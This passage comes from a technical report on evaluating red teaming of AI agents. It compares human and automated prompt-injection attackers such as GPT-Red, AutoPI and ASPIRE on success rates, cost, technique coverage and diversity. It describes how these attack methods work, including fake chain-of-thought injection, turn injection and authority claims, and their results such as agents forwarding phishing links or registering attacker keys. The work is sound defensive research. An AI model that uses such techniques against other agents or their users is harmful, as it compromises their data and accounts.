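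Wan and colleagues relied on one person's labels, and the difference the classifier found between the models was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Large differences depended much less on the choice of judge. The other attack, which edits the model to remove its tendency to refuse, scored 58 to 91 percentage points higher than the character search under all eight judges. The choice of judge could therefore easily explain a gap of a few points between people and a program, but probably not a gap of seventy.

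Readers often cannot tell what a judge was supposed to count as harmful. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. Most of the others used a definition from earlier work or left the decision to the judging model.

### GPT‑Red against the Arena's participants

OpenAI reported the largest gap between people and a machine. It set up an internal copy of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the public competition described earlier, with GPT‑5.1 as the target. It reports that its trained attacker, GPT‑Red, succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. GPT‑Red had not trained on these scenarios or goals, but GPT‑5.1 may have been among the older models it trained against.

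OpenAI also tried GPT‑5.5, the model it had built GPT‑Red from. GPT‑5.5 did about as well as people when it wrote a single attack without access to the target, and significantly better when it could test drafts on the target first. That difference must be due to access, since the model was the same. GPT‑Red, with the same kind of access, did best of all. It tended to make more test queries than GPT‑5.5, but it also did better at the same number of queries, so training explains at least part of its lead over GPT‑5.5.

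The Arena's participants also had access to their targets, but it gave them less information than GPT‑Red can get. They could read the agent's response to a draft but learned the judges' verdict only after submitting it. After every draft, GPT‑Red's testing tool can return the target's full sequence of actions, the probabilities of its words and feedback from judging models. GPT‑Red can also write code that produces and combines variants. Nobody has published a test in which people had the same tool.

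It is also unclear what the 13% measures. In OpenAI's announcement it is a share of scenarios, but in the technical paper it is an "average ASR". It can't be the share of scenarios in which at least one person succeeded. The benchmark that Dziemian and colleagues drew from the competition contains 109 successful human attacks on GPT‑5.1, with at most nine per scenario, so people must have broken at least 13 of the main competition's 37 scenarios, or 35%. The share would be higher still if GPT‑5.1, which took part only in the second half, faced fewer than 37. The 13% can't be the success rate per attempt either, because that was no higher than 8.5% for any model.

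The 13% may instead be the average success of stored human attacks that OpenAI replayed on GPT‑5.1. According to the technical paper, OpenAI started from a dataset of scenarios with human-written attacks, removed each attack and had a model write a replacement. Many of the human attacks could have been written for other models, whereas GPT‑Red wrote its attacks for GPT‑5.1 and tested them on it. On this reading, the comparison shows that GPT‑Red is a strong attacker, but it greatly understates what people can do to a particular target.

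OpenAI's results for GPT‑5.6 have a similar problem. No human attack in the dataset succeeded, after OpenAI discounted one apparent success as a grading error, while GPT‑Red succeeded on a little under 4% of attempts. But the human attacks were months old, and GPT‑Red wrote new ones against GPT‑5.6 itself. To compare the two fairly, OpenAI would have to invite people to attack GPT‑5.6 as well.

A smaller experiment, which involved no people, gives cleaner evidence of what training adds. GPT‑Red and GPT‑5.5 each attempted ten tasks that required making a coding agent leak data. Both could carry lessons from one task to the next, and OpenAI ran each attacker three times. They made similar progress on the easy tasks, but then GPT‑5.5 stalled while GPT‑Red solved harder ones. GPT‑Red also used fewer tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) for what it achieved.

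OpenAI cautions that its results do not show that GPT‑Red is universally better than people, who may find new scenarios or classes of attack that it does not consider. The comparison could not have revealed this advantage because the Arena's organisers had already fixed the scenarios. GPT‑Red has also had less training on images, long conversations and jailbreaks. Ahmad and colleagues find outside human testers most valuable when a model gains a new ability, such as editing part of an image or calling software functions. Nobody yet has enough experience to know what a good benchmark for the ability would measure, so nobody can write a reliable reward for an automated attacker.

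### Who automates on Crucible

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges on the Crucible platform between February 2024 and March 2025. Users chose whether to automate their attempts. In a typical challenge, the user has to extract a secret string guarded by a language model. The platform confirms each solution automatically, so judge error is a minor concern.

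The unit of analysis is a user-challenge pair, which covers all of one user's work on one challenge. Users solved the challenge in 69.5% of the pairs where they used any automation and in 47.6% of the others. Only 347 pairs, about 5%, involved automation.

The choice of challenge explains very little of why automating users succeeded more often than manual users. Based on the success rates that Mulla and colleagues publish for each challenge, manual users would have solved about 48% if they had been spread over the challenges in the same proportions as automating users, which is almost exactly what they did solve. Manual users never solved two of the challenges, and leaving those out narrows the gap from about 22 percentage points to 17.

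Differences between the users are harder to rule out. Someone who can write a program to attack a model probably knows more about the subject and cares more about winning than a casual visitor. The median user made 18 attempts, and 41% of users never solved a challenge. Someone who quit after three attempts counts as a manual failure, although that is weak evidence about how well manual red teaming works.

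The classification adds to the problem because it depends partly on how many requests a session contained. Mulla and colleagues first labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual. They then trained a classifier on such labels and used language models to judge uncertain cases. The number of requests was the classifier's strongest signal. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with 8.0 for manual ones. The study therefore compares long automated sessions with mostly short manual ones, and it can't separate the effect of automation from the effect of making about sixty times as many attempts.

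Self-selection can also bias the comparison against automation. Users who succeeded manually took a median of 1.5 minutes, while those who succeeded with automation took 11.6 minutes. Mulla and colleagues note that few people would write a program for a challenge they could solve by hand in five minutes. Many of the quickest successes therefore count as manual, and people use automation on the cases where their first ideas failed.

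In Mulla and colleagues' data, users who only automated solved 76.9% of their pairs, while those who combined automated and manual sessions solved 63.1%. The researchers nonetheless recommend a combination in which people devise a strategy and a program explores its variations. The hybrid users probably did worse partly because many began by hand, got stuck and turned to a program as a last resort. A fair test would randomly assign users to work by hand, by program or with both, and give each group the same time.

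Manual users had a higher success rate than automating users on five of the 30 challenges. On one, the rates were 41% and 25%, and on another they were 33% and 27%. This evidence is thin because each of the five challenges had only about two to fifteen automating users. Two examples suggest why the better method might vary by challenge. One program took 614 attempts to find a wording that made a model reveal a forbidden database table, and few people would have continued for that long. In another challenge, a person presented the request as part of a guessing game and got the secret on the twelfth attempt.

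### The cost of a distinct failure

A success rate doesn't tell a red team what it will get for its money. A more useful measure is the cost of each distinct confirmed failure:

cost per distinct failure = (*S* + *A* + *J* + *R* + *D*) / *F*

Here *S* is the cost of setting up the exercise, including any attacker training, *A* is the cost of all the attempts, and *J* is the cost of judging them. *R* is the cost of rerunning apparent successes to see whether they recur, and *D* is the cost of removing duplicates. *F* is the number of different failures that remain.

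People usually cost less to set up than a trained automated attacker, but more for each attempt. Suppose the owner of the email assistant can either organise a crowd for $5,000 and pay another $400 for each distinct failure, or build an automated attacker for $30,000 and pay another $50 for each. The crowd is cheaper for up to 71 failures, and the automated attacker is cheaper beyond that. If the assistant has only twenty weaknesses, the automated attacker will not repay its cost unless the owner can use it again on later versions.

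Based on the Arena's published figures, its $40,000 prize pool for human red teamers works out at about 15 cents per attempt, 59 cents per submission and $4.63 per success. If each attempt accounts for an equal share of the pool, a success cost about $1.70 against Gemini 2.5 Pro and $29 against Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model. Anthropic's 2025 jailbreak challenge paid $55,000 for about 300,000 interactions, or 18 cents each, close to the Arena's cost per attempt. But only four teams completed the challenge, which works out at $13,750 per winning team, mainly because its target was harder to break.

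Prize money covers only a small part of the work. If each attempt in the Arena took two minutes, participants would have spent about 9,000 hours on the competition. At $20 an hour, their time would be worth $181,000, or $21 per success. Judging can also take as long as attacking, as it did in the STAR exercise.

The best compute figures for automated attackers come from Damianakis and Psounis, who ran their program AutoPI and three rivals against the same open model, Qwen3.6‑35B, on the AgentDojo benchmark. One attempt by AutoPI took about 0.6 seconds of a graphics processor's time (GPU-seconds), including the time used by the target model. AutoDojo, which has a language model improve attacks for each target, took 2.9. PIMiner, which builds a library of strategies before it attacks, took about 14.5. Climbing the Hill, which trains an attacker by reinforcement learning, took 1.8, or at least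 4.7 with its training included.

These differences make equal numbers of attempts a poor basis for comparison. PIMiner's attacker writes about ten thousand tokens per attempt, so ten of its attempts can use more compute than a hundred of AutoPI's. Damianakis and Psounis therefore gave each attacker roughly the same compute. That allowed 41 attempts per scenario for Climbing the Hill, 32 for PIMiner and up to 529 for the full version of AutoPI. Climbing the Hill still broke the most scenarios, 84%, while PIMiner broke 57% and the full AutoPI 43%. Another version of AutoPI, which only reworks the benchmark's stock attack, broke 68% with about three quarters of the compute.

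Damianakis and Psounis also ran the competing methods beyond their equal share of compute. Dividing each run's total compute by its results gives a rough estimate of the compute used per scenario and per technique in AutoPI's taxonomy.

| Attacker | GPU-hours, training included | Scenarios broken | GPU-minutes per scenario | GPU-hours per technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, one pass through the taxonomy | 29 | 230 | 8 | 1.1 |
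| AutoPI, full version | 96 | about 406 | 14 | 3.1 |
| AutoDojo (without the hardest group of tasks) | 51 | about 242 | 13 | 2.4 |
| Climbing the Hill | at least 141 | about 830 | at least 10 | at least 6.7 |
| PIMiner | over 220 | about 620 | over 21 | over 10 |

Climbing the Hill costs less per scenario than the full AutoPI but more than twice as much per technique, because it repeats a few techniques that work. Counting techniques favours AutoPI, which builds its attacks from the same taxonomy used for the count. The short version of AutoPI costs the least on both measures, partly because it stops before using much compute on the difficult scenarios.

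At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, the full AutoPI cost about 47 cents per broken scenario. Each attempt cost about a thirtieth of a cent, hundreds of times less than the Arena's prize money per attempt. This comparison overstates the advantage of machines, because Qwen is a fairly small model that anyone can run, while the Arena's participants mostly attacked large commercial models.

The advantage shrinks against a more robust target. Damianakis and Psounis also tested AutoPI on Claude Haiku 5.5, with up to 529 attempts on each of 97 scenarios. AutoPI broke six, but the benchmark's stock attack had already broken four of those on the first attempt. AutoPI ran the agent about 48,000 times to break the other two. If each run cost one cent in fees to the model's provider, those two would have cost about $240 each. The actual cost is unknown because Damianakis and Psounis leave these fees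 out of their cost figures.

Set-up costs are even less clear. OpenAI compares GPT‑Red's training compute with that of its production models but gives no amount in dollars or GPU-hours, and it doesn't say how much it spent on earlier versions. A company that uses its attacker on every new model can spread this cost over many tests, while an outside researcher with one target cannot. OpenAI describes human exercises as time-intensive to design and run but doesn't say how many hours they take.

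None of these studies reports the full cost of finding a failure. Dziemian and colleagues give the prize pool but not the organisers' salaries, the cost of running the models or the hours that participants worked. Mulla and colleagues record how long users took to solve a challenge, but not how long they spent writing their programs. No study gives the cost of checking the judge, rerunning successful attempts or sorting out duplicates.

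Excluding duplicates and attacks that fail when rerun could change the figures more than anything else. When the organisers reran attacks on the Arena's most robust models, the attacks worked again at least half the time. If half of all 8,648 successes recurred and one in ten of those exposed a distinct weakness, the prize money would be about $93 per distinct weakness, instead of $4.63 per success. If only one in a hundred did, it would be about $925.

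## Measuring how many different failures were found

The cost of finding each distinct failure depends on which failures count as distinct. Suppose two emails each get an email assistant to forward a private message by claiming a manager's authority. A developer would probably count these as one failure. If one claim arrived in a newsletter and the other in a calendar invitation, the developer might count two, because the fixes could differ.

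### Techniques, distances and combinations

Technique coverage is the share of techniques in a fixed taxonomy for which at least one attack succeeded:

technique coverage = techniques with at least one successful attack / all techniques in the taxonomy

The PIAtlas prompt injection taxonomy has 34 techniques. An attacker that succeeds only by claiming authority covers 1 of the 34, or 3%, no matter how many times it succeeds.

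Tava measured narrowing by the average distance in meaning between attacks. This measure needs no taxonomy, so it can pick up a kind of attack that nobody has named. But it also changes with length and irrelevant filler, and a developer can't tell from a distance of 0.47 what to repair.

A third measure, used in *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026), groups tests by their consequence, their method and the environment that carries the attacker's text, such as a mailbox or a calendar. Each combination of the three with at least one success counts as a unique vulnerability.

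These measures can rank the same attackers differently. Suppose the owner of the email assistant adds a second rule, against deleting mail unasked, and two attackers try the same ten scenarios. Attacker A breaks eight, always by claiming authority. It gets the assistant both to forward mail and to delete it through each of three channels: newsletters, calendar invitations and attachments. Attacker B breaks four, using a different technique each time, but always through a newsletter that makes the assistant forward a message.

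| Measure | Attacker A | Attacker B |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios broken (ASR) | 80% | 40% |
| Techniques covered | 1 of 34 (3%) | 4 of 34 (12%) |
| Distinct combinations | 6 | 4 |

Attacker B's results are more useful for training the assistant to resist manipulation, while Attacker A's are more useful for deciding which attachments to block and which actions the user should have to confirm.

Coverage also ignores balance. An attacker with 97 successful claims of authority and one success from each of three other techniques covers four techniques, and so does an attacker with 25 successes from each. He and colleagues measure balance with normalised entropy:

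*H* = −Σ_k *p*_k ln *p*_k / ln *K*

Here *p*_k is the share of successes in category *k*, and *K* is the number of categories. Across the four techniques, the balanced attacker scores 1 and the lopsided one scores 0.12. A second measure, the Gini–Simpson index, is the chance that two successes drawn at random belong to different categories. It is 0.75 for the balanced attacker and 0.06 for the lopsided one.

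### How AutoPI sweeps a taxonomy

AutoPI (Damianakis and Psounis, November 2026) provides the closest test so far of whether an attacker guided by a taxonomy finds more kinds of failure than attackers guided by whether their attacks succeed. It attacks each scenario separately, and its full version has three steps.

AutoPI first tries the benchmark's stock attack. It then goes through 132 sub-techniques, the 131 in PIAtlas plus one that Damianakis and Psounis added for a technique that had none. For each sub-technique, a language model reads the definition and an example, then writes one short line that uses the sub-technique to express the attacker's goal. The model also sees the document that will contain the line, so it can match the style. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to summarise an article and send the summary to a colleague. The seventh attempt, a fake error message placed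 in the article, made the agent send the colleague a phishing link.

In the last step, a judge reads the record of each failed attempt and picks a reason for the failure from a fixed list, for example that the agent treated the line as ordinary data. The writing model uses this diagnosis to produce up to three new variants of the same sub-technique. Each scenario gets at most 529 attempts, made up of one stock attack and up to four attempts at each of 132 sub-techniques.

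To save compute, AutoPI stops testing a scenario after its first success, so the order of the sweep affects which techniques get credit. Damianakis and Psounis put the techniques they thought most promising first and most kinds of obfuscation near the end. AutoPI succeeds in many scenarios before it reaches obfuscation, so obfuscation's share of the successes probably understates how well it works.

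A second strategy, the seed-only version, drops the taxonomy. It starts from the stock attack (the seed) and rewrites it up to 600 times.

### AutoPI against three rivals

Damianakis and Psounis compared AutoPI with the three attackers from the previous section, PIMiner, AutoDojo and the reward-trained Climbing the Hill, on the AgentDojo benchmark with the open model Qwen3.6‑35B as the target. Success rates are per scenario. For these rates, each attacker except AutoDojo used no more compute than the full sweep. AutoDojo used about three times its share, so its rate is an upper bound.

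| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Techniques covered (of 34) | Sub-techniques covered (of 132) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock attack alone | 10.4% | 5 | 5 |
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 | 38 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 | 48 |
| AutoDojo | At most 62.2% (easier three of four task groups) | 21 | 38 |
| AutoPI, full sweep | 42.9% | 31 | 78 |
| AutoPI, seed only | 68.2% | 20 | 35 |

The full sweep broke about half as many scenarios as Climbing the Hill but covered ten more techniques. It also covered more than the 28 techniques that the three rival methods covered combined. The coverage counts come from longer runs in which the rival methods used more than an equal share of compute, so their lower coverage wasn't due to too few attempts.

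The competing methods relied on a few techniques. More than 99% of Climbing the Hill's successful attacks claimed authority, and 95% argued that the agent was obliged to comply. PIMiner's three most common techniques appeared in 93%, 74% and 72% of its successful attacks. Scenario framing, such as presenting the request as fiction, produced one success each for PIMiner and Climbing the Hill and none for AutoDojo. The full sweep produced 16 successes with scenario framing, spread over all four techniques in that class.

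The rivals differ from AutoPI in their prompts and, in two cases, their prior training, as well as in what guides them. Comparing AutoPI's two strategies removes most of these differences, because both use the same writing model and judge. With 529 attempts each, the seed-only strategy broke 67.0% of scenarios using 20 techniques, and the full sweep broke 42.9% using 31. The seed-only strategy found all 20 of its techniques in the first 100 attempts, whereas the sweep had found 24 by then and kept finding more. This is good evidence that the taxonomy itself widened the search.

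The seed-only strategy needs a good seed. Damianakis and Psounis also ran AutoPI on the 41 published scenarios of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, where AgentDojo's stock attack broke none when used unchanged. Rewriting that attack broke 12, while the full sweep broke 14 and covered slightly more techniques. A red team with an attack that nearly works on its email assistant could refine it, while a team without one would do better to run the full sweep.

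### Scoring AutoPI on its own taxonomy

AutoPI writes its attacks from PIAtlas, and the coverage score counts techniques in PIAtlas, so its lead could come from being scored against its own source. Damianakis and Psounis checked for this in several ways.

Claude Opus 5.5 labelled every successful text three times without being told which attacker wrote it or which technique AutoPI had requested. A technique counted if it appeared in at least two of the three labellings. Among successes from the sweep, 78% carried the requested technique, so the score doesn't simply reflect AutoPI's instructions.

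Blind labelling doesn't remove all of AutoPI's advantage. AutoPI's writing model and the labeller read the same technique definitions, so AutoPI's attacks are probably easy to match to a technique. A rival's new technique would get the closest existing label or none. A safety filter also blocked some of the labelling. This removed about 10% of PIMiner's broken scenarios and 5% of Climbing the Hill's from the count, but at most three from any AutoPI run.

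Another bias favours the rivals, because coverage credits every technique in a successful text, even if only one of them persuaded the agent. The rivals' attacks are longer, with a median of 219 words for Climbing the Hill against 31 for the sweep, and typically carry five or six sub-technique labels, against about two for the sweep. To find out which techniques mattered, a red team would have to remove them one at a time and rerun the attack.

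The full sweep's lead over PIMiner shrinks from nine techniques to two and a half when the sample sizes are equal. With 98 successes drawn from each attacker, the full sweep covers 22.9 techniques on average, PIMiner 20.4, AutoDojo 18.9 and Climbing the Hill 16.5. About a quarter of the full sweep's successes came from the stock attack, which uses the same template every time. When Damianakis and Psounis left out the scenarios that this attack breaks and drew 132 successes from each attacker, the sweep covered 26.0 techniques and PIMiner 20.8.

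They also measured diversity without the taxonomy. After masking the attackers' goals, they compared the texts' meanings and calculated a Vendi score, which estimates how many completely different texts would have the same variety. With one language model used to measure meaning, the full sweep and PIMiner both scored 9.7. With another, PIMiner scored 13.9 and the others at most 11.8. When they excluded the scenarios that the stock attack had broken, the sweep scored highest with both models. Overall, PIMiner's attacks are about as varied in meaning as AutoPI's, but they cover fewer named techniques.

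The order reverses on the Arena's scenarios. With eight successes each, PIMiner covers 16.9 techniques, Climbing the Hill 13.5 and the full sweep 8.8. Small samples favour attackers that put many techniques into each text, and PIMiner also leads on AgentDojo when the results are cut to eight successes. The sweep takes the lead on AgentDojo at about 60 successes, but no attacker had more than 13 labelled successes on the Arena, too few to tell whether the sweep would have overtaken the other attackers there.

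Results against Claude Haiku 5.5, the most robust target, come from even fewer successful attacks. The full sweep covered five of the six classes, compared with four for Climbing the Hill, two for PIMiner and one for AutoDojo. Damianakis and Psounis describe this as 25% to 400% more coverage. But the full sweep succeeded in only six of 97 scenarios, and the stock attack, which alone covers three classes, accounts for four of them. The other two classes come from the remaining two successes, so one more success for a rival method could have changed the ranking.

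AutoPI's advantage in coverage is therefore well supported for one open model on AgentDojo, where every attacker succeeded often, but it is smaller than it appears from the figures of 31 and 22. There is hardly any evidence either way for models that resist nearly every attack.

### Searching for new consequences

AutoPI varies the wording of attacks on goals set by a benchmark. ASPIRE, which a team led by researchers at Google published in October 2026, also chooses the goals. It analyzes an agent's tools and maps how outside text could reach them. For example, text in a calendar entry could pass through the agent's planning to an outgoing email. Two language models then propose tests. The Explore model proposes tests for consequences that no test has yet produced, and the Exploit model proposes tests meant to repeat known successes and extend them to other methods and environments. Another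 model writes the attack and a harmless user request that will lead the agent to read it.

He and colleagues ran ASPIRE with both models and with each one alone. Success rates here are per test.

| Search | ASR | Unique vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

The Exploit model had the higher success rate, but the Explore model found more than three times as many vulnerabilities. Part of this gap comes from the design, because the Exploit model working alone could use only the candidates from ASPIRE's first look at the agent. The comparison shows how misleading a success rate can be, but it does not show how much a reward for success would have narrowed an unrestricted search.

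The extra range exposed failures that a fixed set of goals might have missed. In a simulated chat workspace, ASPIRE hid its text in the title of an empty channel, and the agent invited outsiders to join. In a code repository, ASPIRE got the agent to register an attacker's access key, which would have kept working after the conversation ended. Each confirmed vulnerability cost between 23 cents and $2 in model fees to find.

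ASPIRE's success rates are not comparable with those of attackers that must pursue assigned goals, because ASPIRE could choose easier goals and also write the user's request. Three attackers with assigned goals succeeded in fewer than 1% of tests in the same environments.

A count of combinations also depends on how finely the search names its consequences. If ASPIRE listed "sends a private email" and "discloses private mail" separately, it would count an extra vulnerability without finding anything new. To prevent this, He and colleagues instruct the Explore model not to rename a consequence it has already listed.

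An agent has a finite list of tools, so counting the ones exploited shows how much is left to find, unlike the number 96, which has no natural maximum. ASPIRE exploited 60 of the 61 tools that read outside content, but only 52 of the 90 that change something, for example by sending a message or moving money. Most of the gap came from one benchmark, AgentDyn, where an attack often has to get the agent through several steps before the agent can use a harmful tool. The owner of the email assistant could list its tools and see that nobody had got it to change a forwarding rule.

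A set of attacks can be more diverse in its methods than in its consequences. When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and the stronger Gemini 3.7 Flash ran ASPIRE's search, their methods were almost equally varied, with normalised entropies of 0.77 and 0.78. But Flash-Lite's methods led to the same few kinds of harm, giving it an entropy of only 0.59 for consequences, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

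The choice of measure can also change which defence looks best. PI‑Guard, a trained injection detector, lowered ASPIRE's success rate the most on both benchmarks. But MELON, which reruns a task without the user's request to see which actions the agent takes anyway, removed more vulnerabilities, cutting the total from 96 to 78, compared with 84 for PI‑Guard. All six of ASPIRE's injection methods still worked against each defence.

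### When a restricted attacker does better

An attacker restricted to a single technique can break a model in more scenarios than one free to use any technique. Damianakis and Psounis cite an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). A general adaptive attacker broke Gemini 3.8 Flash in 40% of scenarios at 150 attempts. The success rate rose to 64% when Google restricted the attacker to turn injection, a form of structural spoofing that makes the injected text look like a separate turn in the conversation.

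One possible reason is that a general attacker divides its attempts among techniques. Suppose turn injection works on the email assistant in 1% of attempts. An attacker that uses 25 of its 150 attempts on turn injection has a 22% chance of at least one success, while one that uses all 150 has a 78% chance. The general attacker may also have settled on another technique that looked better early on.

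A high survival rate against a general attacker can hide a weakness to one technique. Damianakis and Psounis measure this with *R*_c, the share of scenarios in which a target survives the best attacker restricted to techniques in class *c*. A red team that tests only some classes finds only the lowest *R*_c among those, and the lowest across all classes may be far below it. If the email assistant survives 90% of scenarios against claims of authority, 85% against obfuscation and 40% against forged tags, a red team that skips forged tags will report a worst case of 85% instead of 40%.

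The remedy is to run a separate restricted attacker for each class, which for PIAtlas means six full searches instead of one. Starting with a short search of every class and running full searches only where some attacks succeed would require less searching. It could still miss a class where attacks succeed only after a long search.

### Coverage of policies

Red teams can also measure coverage over the rules that a model might break. Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak-Zero*, use the 14 safety policies of Llama Guard, a filter from Meta, on subjects such as violent crime, privacy and elections. An attacking model reads a policy and writes thousands of prompts intended to produce a response that violates it. Their measure is

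coverage = (1 / *PL*) Σ_p Σ_l 1[*x*_pl > *N*]

where *P* is the number of policies, *L* the number of languages and *x*_pl the number of different successful prompts for policy *p* in language *l*. The bracket equals 1 if that number exceeds the threshold *N*, and 0 otherwise. With 10,000 attempts and a threshold of 1,000, a policy counts as covered only if more than 10% of the attempts succeed. In the main experiments, all in English, a prompt succeeded only if all five of the target's responses to it broke the policy.

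AutoPI counts a technique after one success, so its score measures something different from Hu and colleagues' score. Under their rule, a policy with 900 successful prompts in 10,000 would not count as covered. The threshold keeps a few chance successes from raising the score, but it suits common failures better than rare, serious ones. A developer would want to know about even one prompt that reliably produced instructions for a weapon.

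Hu and colleagues measure diversity separately, by sorting up to 1,000 successful prompts per policy into topics. Against Llama 3.1 8B, an attacking model without special training covered nine of the 14 policies, with an average of 196 topics each. Training it on its own successes raised coverage to 13 policies but lowered the average to 182 topics. When the researchers removed near-duplicates from a larger pool of training examples, the attacker covered 12 policies and averaged 346 topics, nearly twice as many.

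They also score how closely prompts resemble those of real users. Training for this resemblance somewhat reduced coverage and diversity too. They suggest choosing the measure by purpose: coverage for discovering risks, diversity for safety training, and resemblance to real prompts for estimating how often a product will fail in ordinary use.

### Why training data needs variety

Developers often train models on the attacks that a red team finds, so a model can remain vulnerable to the kinds of attack the team missed. According to SecurityWeek, Google trained Gemini 2.5 on a large set of realistic scenarios containing prompt injections that automated red teaming had generated to target sensitive information. The model learned to ignore the injections and carry out the user's request.

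The most direct evidence that narrow sets of attacks protect poorly is the experiment described at the start of this report, in which training on attacks that mostly followed two templates made a model slightly more vulnerable to another family of attacks. Damianakis and Psounis cite a study of jailbreaks in which models resisted unseen attacks better when the training set covered more of the skills that attackers use. The set stayed the same size, so size can't explain the benefit. They also cite a study which found that training on attacks protected least against attacks unlike those in the training set.

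Anthropic saw a similar effect while developing a model. After it trained early versions to recognise injections in tool results, they became more likely to follow malicious instructions in text that a user had pasted. An email assistant with this flaw might ignore an instruction in a newsletter but follow it if the user copied the newsletter into the chat.

Training on a narrow set of attacks sometimes appears to work. The SecAlign paper reported that a model trained with its method on two simple kinds of attack also resisted stronger ones it had not seen. Adaptive attackers later broke the method's successor, Meta‑SecAlign. The earlier result may have reflected the limits of the attacks available for testing, although the later failure involved a different version.

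An attacker that adapts can still succeed against a model trained on varied attacks. Hu and colleagues trained a target model to refuse the prompts their attacker had found, retrained the attacker on the updated target, and repeated the cycle. After two rounds, the attacker's average success rate had dropped from 48% to 39%, and its prompts still covered 306 topics per policy, compared with 321 at the start. They didn't run the same cycle with a narrow set of attacks, so the experiment doesn't show how much the variety helped.

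Nobody has yet tested whether training on AutoPI's wider range of attacks makes a model better at resisting attacks. Damianakis and Psounis released the attacks but didn't train a model on them. To test this fairly, researchers would train copies of one model on equal numbers of attacks from AutoPI and from each rival, then attack all the copies with techniques absent from every training set.

### What filled and empty cells mean

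A technique is covered if it has broken the target at least once. Hu and colleagues point out that high coverage on their measure can therefore mean that the red team is good, that the target is weak, or both. Coverage scores can only be used to compare red teams tested on the same target, or targets tested by the same red team.

Defending against the attack that filled a cell doesn't protect the model from other attacks in that cell. Suppose the email assistant leaks a message after reading an official-looking notice, and the owner trains it to ignore such notices. It may still obey a note that claims to come from the user's manager, which also appeals to authority. Broad categories can hide these gaps. AutoPI's full sweep covered 91% of the techniques in PIAtlas but only 59% of the sub-techniques.

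Empty cells are just as hard to interpret. The full sweep never succeeded with fragmentation, rewording or emotional appeal. It tried every sub-technique up to four times in each of about 540 scenarios that it never broke, or roughly 2,000 attempts per sub-technique. Yet each of these techniques appeared in a successful attack by at least one rival. The techniques may work when a different attacker uses them, or only in combination with others, and the sweep did not deliberately try combinations. They may also have contributed nothing to the rivals' successes.

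He and colleagues handle this by separating confirmed vulnerabilities from partial successes, failures and untested combinations in ASPIRE's final map, which doesn't treat a failure as proof of security. The map also records where each failed attack stopped, for example whether the agent never read the text or read it and ignored it. If the email assistant never opened the attachment containing a forged tag, the red team hasn't learned whether forged tags work and should try again by putting one in a newsletter that the assistant will read.

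## Estimating what has not been found

Besides listing the known techniques that have not yet worked, a red team can use statistical methods to estimate how many unknown failures remain and how likely the next test is to reveal one. These estimates are based on the failures the team has already found, so the team first has to decide when to count two failures as different.

### What makes a failure new

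An attack can be new in its wording, in its combination of known techniques, or in its class. Suppose the email assistant forwards a private message after reading a newsletter that claims a manager's authority. A second newsletter that rephrases the claim is new only in its wording. A third that puts the claim inside a forged system tag is new in combining two known techniques. An attack belongs to a new class, such as a seventh in PIAtlas, if it works through a part of the text that no existing class covers.

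New wordings almost never run out. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem outside red teaming. Sampled items, such as grading criteria, were grouped by the words they shared. When the groups were narrow, nearly every item was alone in its group, and the estimated chance that the next item would start a new group stayed near 100%.

The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena shows how much the number of strategies counted in one set of attacks depends on how they are grouped. Dziemian and colleagues had a language model describe the strategies in each entry, which gave more than 150,000 descriptions. They grouped these by meaning into nearly 1,000 clusters, then merged the clusters into the 27 strategies in the published results.

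New combinations of strategies also take a long time to run out. Attempts in the Arena used four strategies on average, and 27 strategies allow 17,550 different sets of four, so participants could have kept producing new combinations long after they stopped inventing strategies. The published analysis can't show whether they had stopped, because the researchers drew up the list of strategies from the whole competition and then sorted the same attempts into it. A better test would be to build the list from the first half of the competition and count the attempts in the second half that don't fit it.

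A developer may care most about whether an attack needs a new fix. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) allow for this in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* by counting a failure as new if no fix made so far would prevent it. Under that definition, the reworded newsletter counts as a new failure if the email assistant's owner blocked only the original wording, but not if the owner made the assistant check the sender's authority.

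### The case of fake chain-of-thought attacks

Reasoning models write out their thinking, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. In a fake chain-of-thought attack, the attacker supplies text that imitates this reasoning, and the model treats it as its own. As noted earlier, both people and a machine found this technique, so it is a useful case for studying where new attacks come from.

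OpenAI says the technique was "independently novel" when GPT‑Red found it and credits Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, with discovering it concurrently. But participants in the Arena also used it nearly 13,900 times in late 2025. OpenAI doesn't say when GPT‑Red found it, so outsiders can't tell who was first.

It is unclear how much the attack owes to mechanism-driven red teaming. Ye and colleagues present it as a test of a theory, but in an online account they write that they developed it in late 2025 for a red-teaming contest that OpenAI held on Kaggle, months before the paper appeared. OpenAI's reasoning models had a very distinctive style at the time, with terse sentences and frequent discussion of safety rules, and a contestant could have thought of copying it without any theory.

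However, the theory and the attack seem to have developed together. Durner, a fellow contestant, writes in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* that the entry already included a classifier, trained on the model's internal activity, that identified the injected text as the model's own reasoning. It is unclear from either account which idea came first, so the case doesn't show that a theory can predict a new kind of attack before anyone has tried it.

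Whether the technique is a new class of attack depends on the taxonomy. In PIAtlas it would probably count as structural spoofing, alongside forged system tags, because it makes text appear to come from a trusted source. By Li and colleagues' practical definition it was new, because existing defences did not stop it. OpenAI reports that GPT‑5.1, which had substantial training against injections, resisted only 5.2% of a set of fake chain-of-thought attacks, while GPT‑5.6, which was trained on GPT‑Red's attacks, resisted 95.9%.

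### Role confusion

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's messages, web pages and its own earlier reasoning as one stream of text. Software adds tags that mark the role of each part. Ye and colleagues theorize that models infer each part's role mainly from how the text sounds. Text that imitates a trusted role would therefore gain that role's authority, whatever its tag. They call this role confusion.

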